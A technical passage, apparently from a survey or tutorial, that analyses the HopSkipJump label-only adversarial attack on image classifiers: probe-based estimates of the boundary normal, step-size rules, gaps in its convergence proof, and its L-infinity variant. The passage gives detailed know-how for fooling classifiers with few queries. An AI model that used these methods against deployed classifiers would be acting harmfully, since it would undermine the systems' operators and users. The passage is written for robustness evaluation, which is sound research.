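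Scores also allow better methods than averaging, though. Each finite difference is a linear equation in the d unknown entries of the gradient, so d probes in independent directions determine all of it, apart from the error due to curvature. With fewer probes, an attacker can choose directions at right angles to each other and compute the projection of the gradient onto the space they span. Ma and colleagues cite this projection as the best estimate obtainable from those directions. Its squared alignment averages B/d. On CIFAR-10, the three approaches need roughly these numbers of probes:

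| Method | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, independent directions, averaged | 1,600 | 21,000 |
| Scores, independent directions, averaged | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Scores, perpendicular directions, projected | 770 | 2,500 |

An attacker who sees only labels needs about twice as many probes as the best score-based method for a rough estimate of the normal direction, and about eight times as many for an accurate one. HopSkipJump works with rough estimates, where this disadvantage is smallest.

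An attacker who sees only labels cannot estimate the length of the gradient, because scaling the scores changes that length but not the labels. *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators* (2022) therefore measures the error of a comparison-based estimator on a different scale than it uses for estimators that use function values. HopSkipJump does not need the length, because it sets its step sizes from the distance to x*.

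### One-bit compressed sensing

Compressed sensing methods recover a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are close to zero. The one-bit version uses only the sign of each measurement. Cai and colleagues apply it by treating the unknown gradient as the signal.

In comparison-based optimisation, the only information available is which of two points has the higher function value. One example is tuning an exoskeleton for people with impaired walking. A user may find it hard to put a number on comfort but can usually tell which of two settings is more comfortable. Labels near the decision boundary provide the same kind of comparison. Because S(x) = 0 at a boundary point x, the indicator at x + δu shows whether S is higher there than at x.

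Their algorithm draws m directions u uniformly from the sphere and records the sign y of each comparison. It then finds the vector v that maximises

Σ y·(u·v),

subject to two limits: the length of v is at most 1, and the absolute values of its entries add up to at most √s. The number s describes roughly how many entries of the gradient matter. Without the limit on the sum, the solution would be Σ y·u scaled to length 1, which is exactly the direction of HopSkipJump's plain average. When the limit takes effect, it shrinks the entries and sets the smallest ones to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.

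The accuracy guarantee relies on a theorem by Plan and Vershynin. As Cai and colleagues restate it, a number of measurements proportional to s·log(2d/s) is enough for any fixed accuracy. Some signs can be wrong, as long as each is correct with probability q above one half. The required number of measurements grows as 1/(q − 1/2)², as in *PopSkipJump*.

If every entry matters, s equals d and the required number of probes is proportional to the dimension, as it is for HopSkipJump. The number can be much smaller if only a few entries matter. For CIFAR-10, s·log(2d/s) is about 2,100 at s = 3,072 and about 160 at s = 30, a factor of 13. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these values are not query counts.

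HopSkipJump's estimate does not improve when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, because its probes are equally likely to point in any direction. Its alignment depends on d and B but not on the direction of the normal. The guarantee from Cai and colleagues does not carry over directly to image classifiers, because it assumes a convex function, one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and the margin function of a neural network is generally not convex. QEBA, a later attack, also relies on the gradient having a simpler structure than d free numbers. It restricts its probes to a smaller space of directions, whose dimension replaces d in the alignment formula, but it misses any part of the normal outside that space.

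The proof by Cai and colleagues also sets aside a band of directions in which curvature might reverse the comparison. They use convexity to show that comparisons inside the band are correct at least half the time, and claim that at least half of all probes fall outside it. In high dimensions, the share outside can be as low as about 32%, because it approaches the probability that a standard normal variable is more than 1 away from zero. This changes the constant in their theorem but not how the required number of probes depends on s and d.

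### The 2025 analysis of ray-search attacks

Ma and colleagues analyse a similar estimate in ray-search attacks, another family of label-only attacks. These attacks search for the direction θ from the original image that minimises g(θ), the distance along that direction to the nearest adversarial point.

Computing g for a new direction takes a full binary search. Sign-OPT, a ray-search attack from 2020, avoids most of these searches. It adds a small random vector σu to θ, then queries the point at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If the classifier still gives the correct label there, the boundary is farther away in that direction and the attack records +1. Otherwise it records −1. It multiplies each u by the recorded sign and adds up the results, as HopSkipJump does, with one query per probe.

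The analysis covers a version in which the q probe directions are at right angles to each other. Its Theorem 3.2 proves that the expected alignment with the gradient of g is

√q · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2q/(πd)).

The sum of q perpendicular unit vectors, each multiplied by +1 or −1, has length exactly √q. Its component along the true gradient is the sum of q terms |β|, each with the mean derived earlier. Dividing this component by the length gives the result.

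The theorem is exact for a finite number of probes, but it assumes σ is so small that curvature doesn't affect the signs. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 accounts for curvature but not for the noise of a finite batch. Neither result bounds the two errors together.

Since the proof uses only the signs of products with a fixed vector, the formula would also hold for HopSkipJump at a flat boundary if its probes were perpendicular. HopSkipJump draws its probes independently, but this makes little difference for small batches. On CIFAR-10, 200 perpendicular probes give an expected alignment of 0.204, compared with 0.200 for independent ones. With 1,600 probes, the values are 0.58 and 0.50. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the expected alignment from a single batch of perpendicular probes cannot exceed about 0.80.

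Ma and colleagues also derive the mean squared alignment, (1/d)(2(q − 1)/π + 1), which can be used to calculate how much alignment varies between batches. For 200 probes on CIFAR-10, the expected alignment is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.01, so a batch's alignment will rarely be much higher or lower than expected.

The gradient of g differs from the boundary normal. Changing the length of θ does not change the direction of the ray, so g stays the same and its gradient has no component along the ray. The formula that Ma and colleagues derive for this gradient implies that it is proportional to the part of the normal perpendicular to the ray, with the sign reversed. The sign is reversed because g measures a distance to be reduced, while the normal points towards higher S.

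The difference matters most near the end of a run. At a local minimum, the normal points along the ray, away from x*. The gradient of g is then zero, so a ray-search attack has no direction to estimate. HopSkipJump still has a normal to estimate, although following it no longer helps. An alignment of 0.2 with the gradient of g is therefore not the same as an alignment of 0.2 with the normal.

Ma and colleagues used the analysis to decide when to include a substitute classifier's gradient among the probes. With 200 probes on CIFAR-10, including the gradient improves the expected alignment if the gradient's own alignment is between 0.014 and 0.61. The lower limit is about the average alignment of a random probe. The upper limit exists because the sum gives every probe the same weight, regardless of its alignment. If the substitute's gradient were exactly right, the other 199 probes would contribute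 only noise, and the combined estimate would have an alignment of 1/√200, or 0.07. Their Prior-OPT attack avoids this by measuring g along the substitute's gradient with a binary search, which takes several more queries but lets the attack give a good direction more weight.

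## Choosing the step size, and what the convergence theorem proves

The estimated normal direction, scaled to a unit vector v, tells the attack which way to move but not how far. In cycle t, the L2 version first tries a step of

ξ = ‖x_t − x*‖ / √t,

where x_t is the current boundary point. It queries x_t + ξv, and if that point is not adversarial, it halves ξ and queries again, until a point is. The binary search then runs from the new point back towards x*. A run of 25,000 queries has about 50 cycles, so the first step tried falls from the whole distance to x* to about a seventh of it.

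Each halving of the step takes one query. In one example, x* is at (0, 0) and the adversarial region is a horizontal band between heights 1 and 2. The point (3, 1) is 3.16 from x*, so a first step of that length along the exact normal lands at height 4.16, above the band. Halving the step gives a height of 2.58, which is still too high. Halving it again, to 0.79, gives a height of 1.79, which is inside the band.

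The halving always ends if the labels are consistent, because the binary search leaves x_t slightly inside the adversarial region and a small enough step stays there. But if v points to the wrong side of the boundary, a step succeeds only if it is about as short as the distance from x_t to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, reaching a step that short takes roughly 15 to 20 halvings, after which the point has hardly moved and the cycle has wasted its batch of probes.

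### A flat boundary and an exact normal

Now let everything above height 1 be adversarial, with the attack starting again from (3, 1). The adversarial point nearest x* is (0, 1), at distance 1, so the current point is 3 units too far to the side. The exact normal is (0, 1), and the first step leads to (3, 4.16). The line from there to x* meets the boundary at (0.72, 1), because scaling the point by 1/4.16 reduces its height to 1 and its sideways offset to 0.72.

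| Cycle | Step | Offset after the return | Distance after the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.03 |

Stepping away from x* helps because it makes the return line steeper. Each cycle divides the offset by 1 + ξ, so a longer step is always better here, and a long enough one can bring the point arbitrarily close to (0, 1). The reasons to shrink the steps are curved boundaries, adversarial regions of limited size, and errors in the estimated normal, none of which appear in this example.

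### The same step with a poor estimate

A batch of 100 probes on CIFAR-10 gives an alignment of about 0.14 (0.1425 before rounding). Most of the step is then sideways error. In thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so it is reasonable to place it at right angles to the existing offset. With s for the offset and a for the alignment, a step ξ followed by the return gives

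new distance² = 1 + (s² + (1 − a²)ξ²) / (1 + aξ)².

The numerator contains the old offset and the new error, and the denominator is the shrinkage from the return. From s = 3, the full first step of 3.16 reduces the distance only to 3.15. A step of 0.45, which the rule would give at this distance in cycle 50, reduces it to 3.02. The best step, as²/(1 − a²) = 1.31, reduces it to 2.93.

The best step falls with the square of the offset. At an offset of 0.3 it is only 0.013, so a step length that works well early in a run is far too long near the end. If the attack repeated the same step length indefinitely, the offset would settle where each return removes exactly as much as the new error adds, at

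s² = (1 − a²)ξ / (2a + a²ξ).

The table gives the distance at which progress stops and the number of cycles needed to halve a large offset. The true minimum distance is 1.

| Step length | Final distance, 100 probes | Cycles to halve, 100 probes | Final distance, 700 probes | Cycles to halve, 700 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 0.14 | 1.22 | 35 | 1.08 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 490 | 1.01 | 200 |

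Long steps make fast progress but stop far from the minimum, and short steps do the opposite, which is a reason to start with long steps and shrink them. Larger batches speed up progress and reduce the final distance from the minimum, but each cycle takes more queries. They help most late in a run, when the remaining offset is small and the error matters more, so Chen and colleagues let the batch grow as 100√t.

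If we use both schedules and each new error is again at right angles to the offset, the distance in this example falls from 3.16 to 3.15, 2.88, 2.61, 2.38 and then 2.20. These five cycles use about 840 probes, and almost all of the reduction comes after the first batch.

A cycle can also increase the distance to x*. At an offset of 0.3 in cycle 50, with 700 probes, the rule's step raises it from 1.044 to 1.048. HopSkipJump accepts the move because it checks only that the stepped point is adversarial, not that the search back to the boundary ends closer to x*. The published algorithm returns the last boundary point, which may not be the closest, so an evaluator should record the smallest distance over the whole run.

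### The normal is not the best direction to step in

Stepping straight along the normal is not the best use of a given step length, even when the normal is exact. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) prove this for a flat boundary in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. The points that a step of length R can reach form a sphere of radius R around the current point. The return line should be as steep as possible, and the steepest line from x* that touches the sphere is a tangent. In more than two dimensions there are infinitely many tangents, and the best one lies in the plane that contains x*, the current point and the normal.

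From (3, 1) with R = 1, a step along the normal leads to (3, 2), and the return meets the boundary at distance 1.80 from x*. Stepping to the tangent point (2.4, 1.8) instead reduces this distance to 1.67. This step moves partly sideways, towards the point on the boundary nearest to x*. For curved boundaries, Ma, Guo and colleagues replace the sphere with an ellipsoid, which raises the tangent point further above the boundary.

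Their method, Tangent Attack, still has to estimate the normal from labels, which limits the gain. Xu and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. In targeted attacks on the network Inception-v4, the mean L2 distance after 2,000 queries was 79.00 for HopSkipJump and 61.99 for Tangent Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 19.52 and 17.32, respectively. On another network, Swin Transformer, Tangent Attack had a similar early advantage, but it was gone by 20,000 queries, when the distances were 12.75 for HopSkipJump and 12.89 for Tangent Attack. In untargeted attacks, the two methods had almost equal distances after 10,000 queries on both networks. A tangent step can help most when the sideways offset is large, as it probably is in targeted runs, which start from an unrelated image.

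### What Theorem 1 states

Chen and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for an idealised version of the L2 attack. It assumes that:

- the classifier has two classes;
- the attack knows the exact gradient of the margin function S and steps along it;
- S is twice differentiable, and the limit L from Theorem 2 on how fast its gradient changes holds everywhere no further from x* than the starting point;
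- the length of the gradient stays above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary;
- every return lands exactly on the boundary;
- the step is ξ = ‖x_t − x*‖ · t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1.

The theorem measures progress by an angle. Let r be the cosine of the angle between x_t − x* and the gradient at x_t:

r = (x_t − x*) · ∇S(x_t) / (‖x_t − x*‖ ‖∇S(x_t)‖).

If r = 1, the line from x* meets the boundary at a right angle, and no small move along the boundary shortens the distance to first order. Such a point is called stationary. In the flat example with the exact normal, r is 1 divided by the distance, so it rises from 0.32 to 0.81, then to 0.93 and 0.97.

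Theorem 1 states that, for some constant C and every t,

0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ C · t^(q−1).

The bound falls fastest when q is close to 1/2, but even then a tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as many cycles. At q = 0.51 and t = 50, the bound equals 0.15C. Wherever the line from x* enters the adversarial region, r is at least 0, so 1 − r is already at most 1. The bound is therefore informative in cycle 50 only if C is below about 7. Chen and colleagues give no value for C. They call it universal, but the constants in their proof depend on L, the minimum gradient length and the distance from x*.

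### How the proof works

The proof tracks the squared distance to x* from one cycle to the next. Here η denotes t^(−q), the step size as a fraction of the current distance.

1. The step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 2ηr + η². The return then moves the point a fraction p of the way to x*, which multiplies it by (1 − p)².
2. The old and new points both lie on the boundary, so S is zero at each. A second-order Taylor expansion between them gives a quadratic equation for p. On a flat boundary the solution is p = η/(r + η), and Chen and colleagues use L to bound the effect of curvature.
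3. Combining the two factors, they find that once r is at least η, each cycle multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − c₁η(1 − r²)/r + c₂η², for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The gain is large when the angle is poor. The loss depends only on the step.
4. The boundary is a positive distance from x*, so the distance cannot shrink to zero and the total gain must be finite. The losses also have a finite sum, because η² = t^(−2q) and q is above 1/2. Therefore the sum of η(1 − r²)/r over all cycles is finite.
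5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the terms of this sum are o(1/t), which means that t times the term approaches zero. Dividing by η gives 1 − r = o(t^(q−1)), slightly more than the theorem claims.

The lower limit on q keeps the losses finite, and the upper limit makes the final bound approach zero.

### Two gaps in the proof

Step 2 relies on a lower bound for the return fraction p. The derivation of that bound is valid only if S curves upwards along the return line, which the assumptions do not guarantee. In one counterexample, the adversarial region is a disc of radius 1 centred at (4, 0), x* is at the origin, and S is 1 minus the squared distance from the disc's centre. At the boundary point (3.29, 0.71), a step of a tenth of the distance to x* gives p = 0.125, but the proof's inequality requires at least 0.195.

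This error can probably be fixed. Solving the quadratic for either sign of the curvature still gives a gain of at least a constant times η(1 − r²), minus a loss of order η². This bound is enough to show that the sum of η(1 − r²) is finite.

The last step of the proof has a more serious problem, because a series of positive terms can converge even though some of its terms are much larger than 1/t. Olivier's theorem, from 1827, guarantees terms of order o(1/t) only if the terms never increase. In *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series*, Niculescu and Prăjitură (2012) give a convergent series that fails this condition. Its nth term is (log n)/n when n is a perfect square and 1/n² otherwise. At n = 10,000, n times the nth term is 9.2, and this product is larger still at later squares. Chen and colleagues do not show that their terms decrease from cycle to cycle.

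Without such a condition, convergence does not follow, even with no stated rate. If r were 0.5 in cycles 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 in all the others, the sum of η(1 − r²) would be 0.75 times the sum of k^(−2q), which is finite for every q above 1/2. Yet r would keep returning to 0.5. A lemma in *On Markov Chain Gradient Descent* (2018) deals with weighted sums of this kind and adds a third condition for the same reason. The written argument does not rule out this sequence of values for r, but no classifier is known to produce it, so it is not a counterexample to Theorem 1.

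Three weaker conclusions are available:

- **The best cycle so far.** The weights η add up to roughly T^(1−q)/(1 − q) over the first T cycles. Since the weighted sum is finite, the smallest value of 1 − r among those cycles is at most a constant times T^(q−1). This is the rate in the theorem, but for the best cycle rather than every cycle.
- **Almost all cycles.** Niculescu and Prăjitură cite a result by Šalát and Toma that needs no decreasing terms. Applied here, it means that for any fixed positive multiple of t^(q−1), the share of cycles in which 1 − r exceeds it approaches zero.
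- **Every cycle, without a rate.** A lemma in *Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms for Large-Scale Optimization* (2013) would make r approach 1 if it changed by at most a fixed multiple of η per cycle.

The condition in the third case is plausible because r varies smoothly along a smooth boundary and the steps shrink with η. It fails if a return to the boundary lands on a distant part of it, which can happen when the line crosses the boundary several times. Chen and colleagues' assumptions do not rule this out.

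### From the theorem to the attack

The attack uses a step size with q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes because η² is then 1/t and the losses in the proof add up to infinity. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe their rule as suggested by the theorem. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many cycles. Over a real run, the exclusion makes little difference, because at cycle 50 a step with q = 0.51 is only 4% shorter than one with q = 0.5.

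Replacing the exact gradient with an estimate from labels matters far more. Chen and colleagues say their convergence analysis assumes access to the gradient, and they prove no corresponding result for the label-only algorithm. Theorem 2 does not provide one, because it concerns the average direction of the estimate and not the error in a finite batch. The flat-boundary formula is somewhat encouraging, because the offset at which progress stops goes to zero as the steps shrink and the batches grow. But the formula ignores curvature and the small gap that each binary search leaves.

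The theorem also omits the halving. Its steps all have exactly the prescribed length, and a boundary crossing must exist on the way back. In the real attack, a narrow adversarial region can force many halvings, so the steps may shrink much faster than the theorem allows.

The smoothness assumption is restrictive too. With more than two classes, the untargeted margin depends on the highest score among the wrong classes, and its gradient can jump where two wrong classes tie for that score. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. These make S piecewise smooth, with kinks where a unit's input crosses zero.

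Even if every assumption held, a stationary point need not be the nearest adversarial input. In the earlier example, the run trapped in the farther of the two discs ends with r = 1. A stationary point can even be the farthest point on the boundary. Suppose the correctly classified region is an ellipse centred on x*, extending 3 units to each side and 1 unit up and down. At (3, 0) r is also 1, so an attack with exact gradients that starts there never leaves, although the nearest boundary points are at distance 1. Noise helps in this case because an error in the estimate moves the point slightly off the axis, and following the normal then moves it further round the ellipse towards the closer points.

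### Convergence results for ray-search attacks

Later work proves faster rates for ray-search attacks, which minimise a distance f(θ). Xu and colleagues add momentum, so that each update also uses the direction of earlier ones. For an idealised version of their attack, they prove that the expected gap between f and its minimum after T iterations is of order 1/T². Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT, which has no momentum, is of order (ln T)/T.

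These rates are not comparable with Theorem 1, which bounds an angle and guarantees only a stationary point. Xu and colleagues bound the distance itself relative to the global minimum, assuming that f is smooth and convex.

That assumption conflicts with the definition of f. The length of θ does not affect f, so in two dimensions f depends only on the angle of θ. If f changes with the angle at rate h′ and θ has length ℓ, the determinant of f's matrix of second derivatives is −(h′)²/ℓ⁴. This is negative unless h′ is zero, but a smooth convex function cannot have a negative determinant. The same problem arises in higher dimensions, so f can be smooth and convex only if it is constant. The 1/T² rate may explain why momentum could help, but it is not a guarantee for a real attack.

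### The step-size experiment

Chen and colleagues compared several step-size rules in an appendix, using the L2 attack on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They do not say how many images they sampled. The rules were:

- the distance to x* divided by √t, as in the standard attack;
- the distance divided by t;
- the distance with no division;
- a grid search, which tries a range of step sizes, runs the binary search from each, and keeps the one that ends closest to x*;
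- constant steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0.

All the step-size rules halved the step until it reached an adversarial point. Dividing by √t gave the lowest median distance for a given number of queries. The other two rules that scale with the distance were slightly slower, and the constant steps did worse. Grid search used more queries at first but eventually converged at a comparable rate.

The constant steps probably failed because the right length changes so much during a run. In the main untargeted experiment on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. The standard rule's initial steps at those distances are about 0.23 and 0.02. A constant step of 1.0 is longer than the remaining distance in both cases, while 0.01 is far shorter than the rule's step after 1,000 queries. Halving only shortens steps that leave the adversarial region, so it cannot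 lengthen a step that is too short or correct one that is too long but still lands on an adversarial point.

With the paper's tolerance, each binary search on CIFAR-10 takes 18 queries, so a grid search over ten step sizes would use about 180, more than the first batch of 100 probes. When a batch has 700 probes, the same grid search increases the number of queries in a cycle by only about a quarter.

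The experiment supports the standard rule as a default, but it covers only one network and one dataset, and the rules that scale with distance differed little in performance. It also does not test the theorem, which requires q to lie strictly between 1/2 and 1, because the three rules that scale with distance correspond to q = 1/2, q = 1 and q = 0.

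## Limiting the largest pixel change: the L-infinity version

The L2 version keeps the overall size of a change small but lets any one pixel value change a lot. HopSkipJump's L-infinity version minimises the largest change to any single value. This distance is useful when a defence or benchmark limits the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. It is the default for the FAB attack in the Torchattacks toolkit, and the label-only attack RayS's developers report accuracy at the same limit in their notes on uithub. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues tested defences at 0.3.

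Because HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change, one run per image covers every limit. If the closest adversarial image it finds is at a distance of 0.025, the classifier fails at 8/255, but its robustness at 4/255 remains undecided. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and the attack finds an adversarial image within the limit for 60% of those, the accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. This is an upper bound on the true figure, and the RayS developers warn that for truly robust models a label-only attack may give a higher accuracy than attacks with full access.

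### What changes in each cycle

The batch sizes, the averaging of the probes and the halving of the step are the same in both versions. The differences are:

| | L2 version | L-infinity version |
|---|---|---|
| Step direction | Estimate scaled to length 1 | Sign of each component of the estimate |
| First step tried | L2 distance / √t | L-infinity distance / √t |
| Return to the boundary | Straight line to x* | Clip of every pixel to an interval around x* |
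| Search tolerance θ | d^(−3/2) | d^(−2) |
| Probe radius δ | L2 distance / d | L-infinity distance / d |

The sign is +1 for a positive component and −1 for a negative one, so a step of size ξ moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ξ. On CIFAR-10, this step has a Euclidean length of √3,072 × ξ, or about 55ξ.

After the step, the attack has an adversarial image x̃. The return allows each pixel to differ from the original by at most a radius c and moves any pixel outside that interval to its nearest end:

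clipped pixel i = min{ max{ x̃_i, x*_i − c }, x*_i + c }, where c = α · ‖x̃ − x*‖∞.

Here ‖x̃ − x*‖∞ is the largest pixel change between x* and x̃. At α = 1 the clip leaves x̃ unchanged, and at α = 0 it gives x*. The binary search looks for the smallest α at which the clipped image is still adversarial. As with a search along a straight line, it can miss a closer crossing if the label changes more than once between x* and x̃.

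Holistic AI's code applies the same clip, but its α denotes the radius c itself. Its search therefore runs from 0 to the largest change instead of from 0 to 1.

### One step on three pixels

Suppose an image has three pixel values and x* = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). An image is adversarial if 12 times the change from x* in the first pixel, plus 4 times the change in the second, minus 3 times the change in the third, exceeds 1.9. The attack is at the boundary point (0.3, 0.65, 0.7), and its estimate of the normal, (0.92, 0.31, −0.23), happens to be exact. In the first cycle, each version tries a step as long as its current distance from x*, which is 0.287 in L2 and 0.25 in L-infinity.

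| | L2 version | L-infinity version |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.287 × (0.92, 0.31, −0.23) | 0.25 × (1, 1, −1) |
| Image after the step | (0.565, 0.738, 0.634) | (0.55, 0.90, 0.45) |
| Image after the return | (0.323, 0.514, 0.611) | (0.30, 0.50, 0.50) |
| L2 distance from x* | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| L-infinity distance from x* | 0.123 | 0.100 |

In the L-infinity version, the largest change after the step is 0.5. The search first tries radii of 0.25 and then 0.125, and both clipped images are adversarial. The image clipped at 0.0625 is not adversarial, and the search converges on 0.1. No smaller radius can work, because changes of 0.1 in the best directions add up to exactly 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9.

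Every pixel here ends at the edge of its interval. If the step were half as long, the third pixel would move only to 0.575, which is already inside its interval, so the clip would leave it there. The search would then stop at a radius of 0.114. A straight-line return would instead shrink all three changes by the same factor.

### The misprinted projection

The formula that Chen and colleagues print for this clip is

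max{ min{ x*_i, x*_i + c }, x_i − c },

where x is the image to be clipped. Since c is never negative, the inner minimum is always x*_i, and the formula reduces to max{x*_i, x_i − c}. It subtracts c from every increase, and it cancels every decrease completely. The authors describe the operation in words as a per-pixel clip within a neighbourhood of x*, which matches the code, so the formula is probably a misprint. Swapping x_i and x*_i in the two places where they stand alone or before "− c" gives max{min{x_i, x*_i + c}, x*_i − c}, which is the correct clip.

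The printed version also reverses α, as the paper's equation for the straight line does. It returns x* at α = 1, but Algorithm 1 assumes that this end is adversarial. In the three-pixel example, every midpoint is adversarial under a literal implementation, so the search moves α down to almost 0. It returns about (0.55, 0.90, 0.60), at an L-infinity distance of 0.5, up from 0.25 at the start of the cycle.

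### Why the sign suits this distance

Changing one pixel doesn't increase the L-infinity distance if another pixel already changes by more. The attack should therefore change every pixel by the full allowed amount, ξ, in whichever direction raises the margin function S. For a flat boundary, this sign step raises S the most of any move that changes no value by more than ξ.

In the example, a sign step of 0.25 raises the weighted sum by 19 × 0.25 = 4.75. A step along the normal with the same largest change raises it by only 3.52, because the second and third pixels change by only a third and a quarter of that amount. The difference grows with the number of pixels. If the entries of the normal on CIFAR-10 followed a Gaussian distribution, the sign step would raise S about three times as much as a step along the normal with the same largest change.

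Gradient-based attacks use the sign for the same reason. The Basic Iterative Method repeats small sign steps and clips after each one, and Chen and colleagues note that their update has the same form. The main difference is that the Basic Iterative Method uses a clip radius fixed in advance, whereas HopSkipJump searches for the radius that puts the image on the boundary, where it can use the next batch of probes to estimate the normal.

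### When most of the estimate is noise

The sign step discards the size of each component. This is the right step for the L-infinity distance when the normal is exact, but in a noisy estimate a component's size also indicates how reliable its sign is. A component close to zero is nearly as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, and the attack still moves that pixel by the full ξ.

The flat-boundary analysis of the estimate gives the share of correct signs. Take a normal whose entries all have the same size, 1/√d. Each component of the estimate then has a mean of √(2/π)/d in the right direction and a random error of about 1/√(Bd). The ratio of the two is √(2B/(πd)), and the probability that a standard normal variable falls below this ratio is the chance of a correct sign:

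| Dataset | Correct signs, 100 probes | Correct signs, 700 probes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 50.8% | 52.2% |

With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, 44% of pixels move the wrong way. The step still raises S because the correct moves outnumber the wrong ones, but the increase is only 11% of what a step with all the right signs would give.

Taking signs also lowers the alignment with the normal. When noise dominates every component, the sign vector's alignment is about √(2/π), or 80%, of the estimate's. The attack would need π/2 times as many probes, or 57% more, to make up the difference.

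The loss of alignment can be larger when only a few pixels matter, but it is then less important for the L-infinity distance. Suppose the normal on CIFAR-10 has 30 equal nonzero components and zeros elsewhere. After 100 probes, the signs of those 30 components are right about 93% of the time, so the step produces most of the possible increase in S. The other 3,042 components move at random, which adds nothing to the L-infinity distance as long as none of them changes by more than the 30 do. Their movement does increase the L2 distance and can make the change look like noise.

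Repeated cycles correct many of the wrong signs. In the earlier case where every pixel matters equally, with 700 probes on CIFAR-10, 65% of the signs are correct and 35% are wrong, a net share of only 30%. If the attack set each pixel to one end of its interval from a single batch, it would therefore need a radius 3.4 times the minimum. With steps of about a seventh of the current distance, as in cycle 50, one wrong sign moves a pixel only part of the way across its interval, and later batches usually move it back. If the attack kept taking such steps and the errors were independent, the radius would settle at about 1.2 times the minimum, and shorter steps would bring it closer to the minimum.

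### Theorem 1 does not cover this version

Chen and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the L2 update. They justify using the sign of the gradient estimate in the L-infinity update by "faster convergence in practice" and cite earlier gradient-based attacks that also use the sign. The L-infinity version takes its step-size rule, the distance divided by √t, from the L2 case.

The proof does not apply here without changes, because it relies on the straight return and on the angle between x − x* and the normal. In the three-pixel example, the cosine of this angle is 0.84 rather than 1 at the best L-infinity solution, (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), so by the theorem's measure the attack would appear unfinished even there.

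A suitable measure for this distance would be

(x − x*) · ∇S(x) / (‖x − x*‖∞ · ‖∇S(x)‖₁),

where ‖∇S(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if every pixel that affects S has changed by the full radius in the right direction. In the example it rises from 0.4 to 1 in one cycle. An evaluator who has the model's gradients can compute it at the end of a run, although a value of 1 does not rule out a closer adversarial region elsewhere.

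In both versions, Theorem 2 bounds the angle between the estimate and the true normal, but the bound does not apply to the signs of the estimate. Suppose the true normal is (2, 2, 1)/3 and the estimate is (1, −0.1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.56, so a short step along the estimate would keep the image adversarial. The signs are (1, −1, −1), and a step in that direction lowers S. With thousands of pixels, such reversals are very unlikely because many small errors largely cancel. If the normal is spread over all the pixels of an ImageNet photograph, the expected rise in S is about six standard deviations above zero even with 100 probes.

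### The tolerance and the probe radius

The L-infinity version needs a finer tolerance because an error in the clip radius can shift every pixel at once, which makes it up to √d times as large in Euclidean length. With θ = d^(−2), the search takes 2 × log₂ d queries, rounded up. Holistic AI again uses a coarser value, here 0.01/d:

| Dataset | θ = d^(−2) | Queries | θ = 0.01/d | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
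| MNIST | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 24 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 |
| ImageNet | 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 35 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 |

With the paper's tolerance, this is 6 more queries per search than the L2 version on CIFAR-10 and 9 more on ImageNet. On ImageNet, at least the last 11 of the 35 queries change bright pixels by less than single precision can reliably represent.

The probe radius is a more serious problem. At an L-infinity distance of 0.03 on ImageNet, the paper's rule gives δ = 0.03/150,528, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. This is the Euclidean length of the whole displacement, so a typical pixel value moves by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a hundredth of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers above 0.5. Rounding would leave pixel values above 0.5 unchanged in every probe.

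Holistic AI's code avoids this. It sets δ to d·θ times the distance, which with its own θ is 1% of the distance for any image size. In the first cycle, it instead sets δ to a tenth of the pixel range. At a distance of 0.03 on ImageNet, a probe then typically changes each pixel by about 8 × 10⁻⁷, which single precision can represent. The code also draws its L-infinity probes from a cube and then scales them to length 1, while the paper draws them from a sphere. In high dimensions, this barely changes the estimate unless a few pixels dominate the normal.

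### Making sure the right version ran

Some toolkits run this version only if the evaluator requests it. HEART defaults to L2 and logs L2 distances even when the attack minimises L-infinity. A logged distance of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 could belong to an image whose pixel values are all within 8/255 of the original, so the evaluator should compute the largest change from the images.

A Foolbox 2 user reported on GitHub that HopSkipJump ran with the L2 constraint even though the call specified L-infinity. According to a reply, the attack's code read its own default distance instead of the one passed to it. The images from such a run are still adversarial, and the largest pixel change in each is a valid upper bound on the smallest L-infinity change that would fool the model, but probably a much looser bound than an L-infinity run would give.

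The output usually shows which version ran. The L-infinity version clips every pixel change larger than the radius to exactly the radius, so many pixels should share the largest change, apart from rounding and pixels that have reached 0 or 1. After an L2 run, normally only one or a few pixels change by the largest amount.

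## Running the attack from a toolkit and counting its queries

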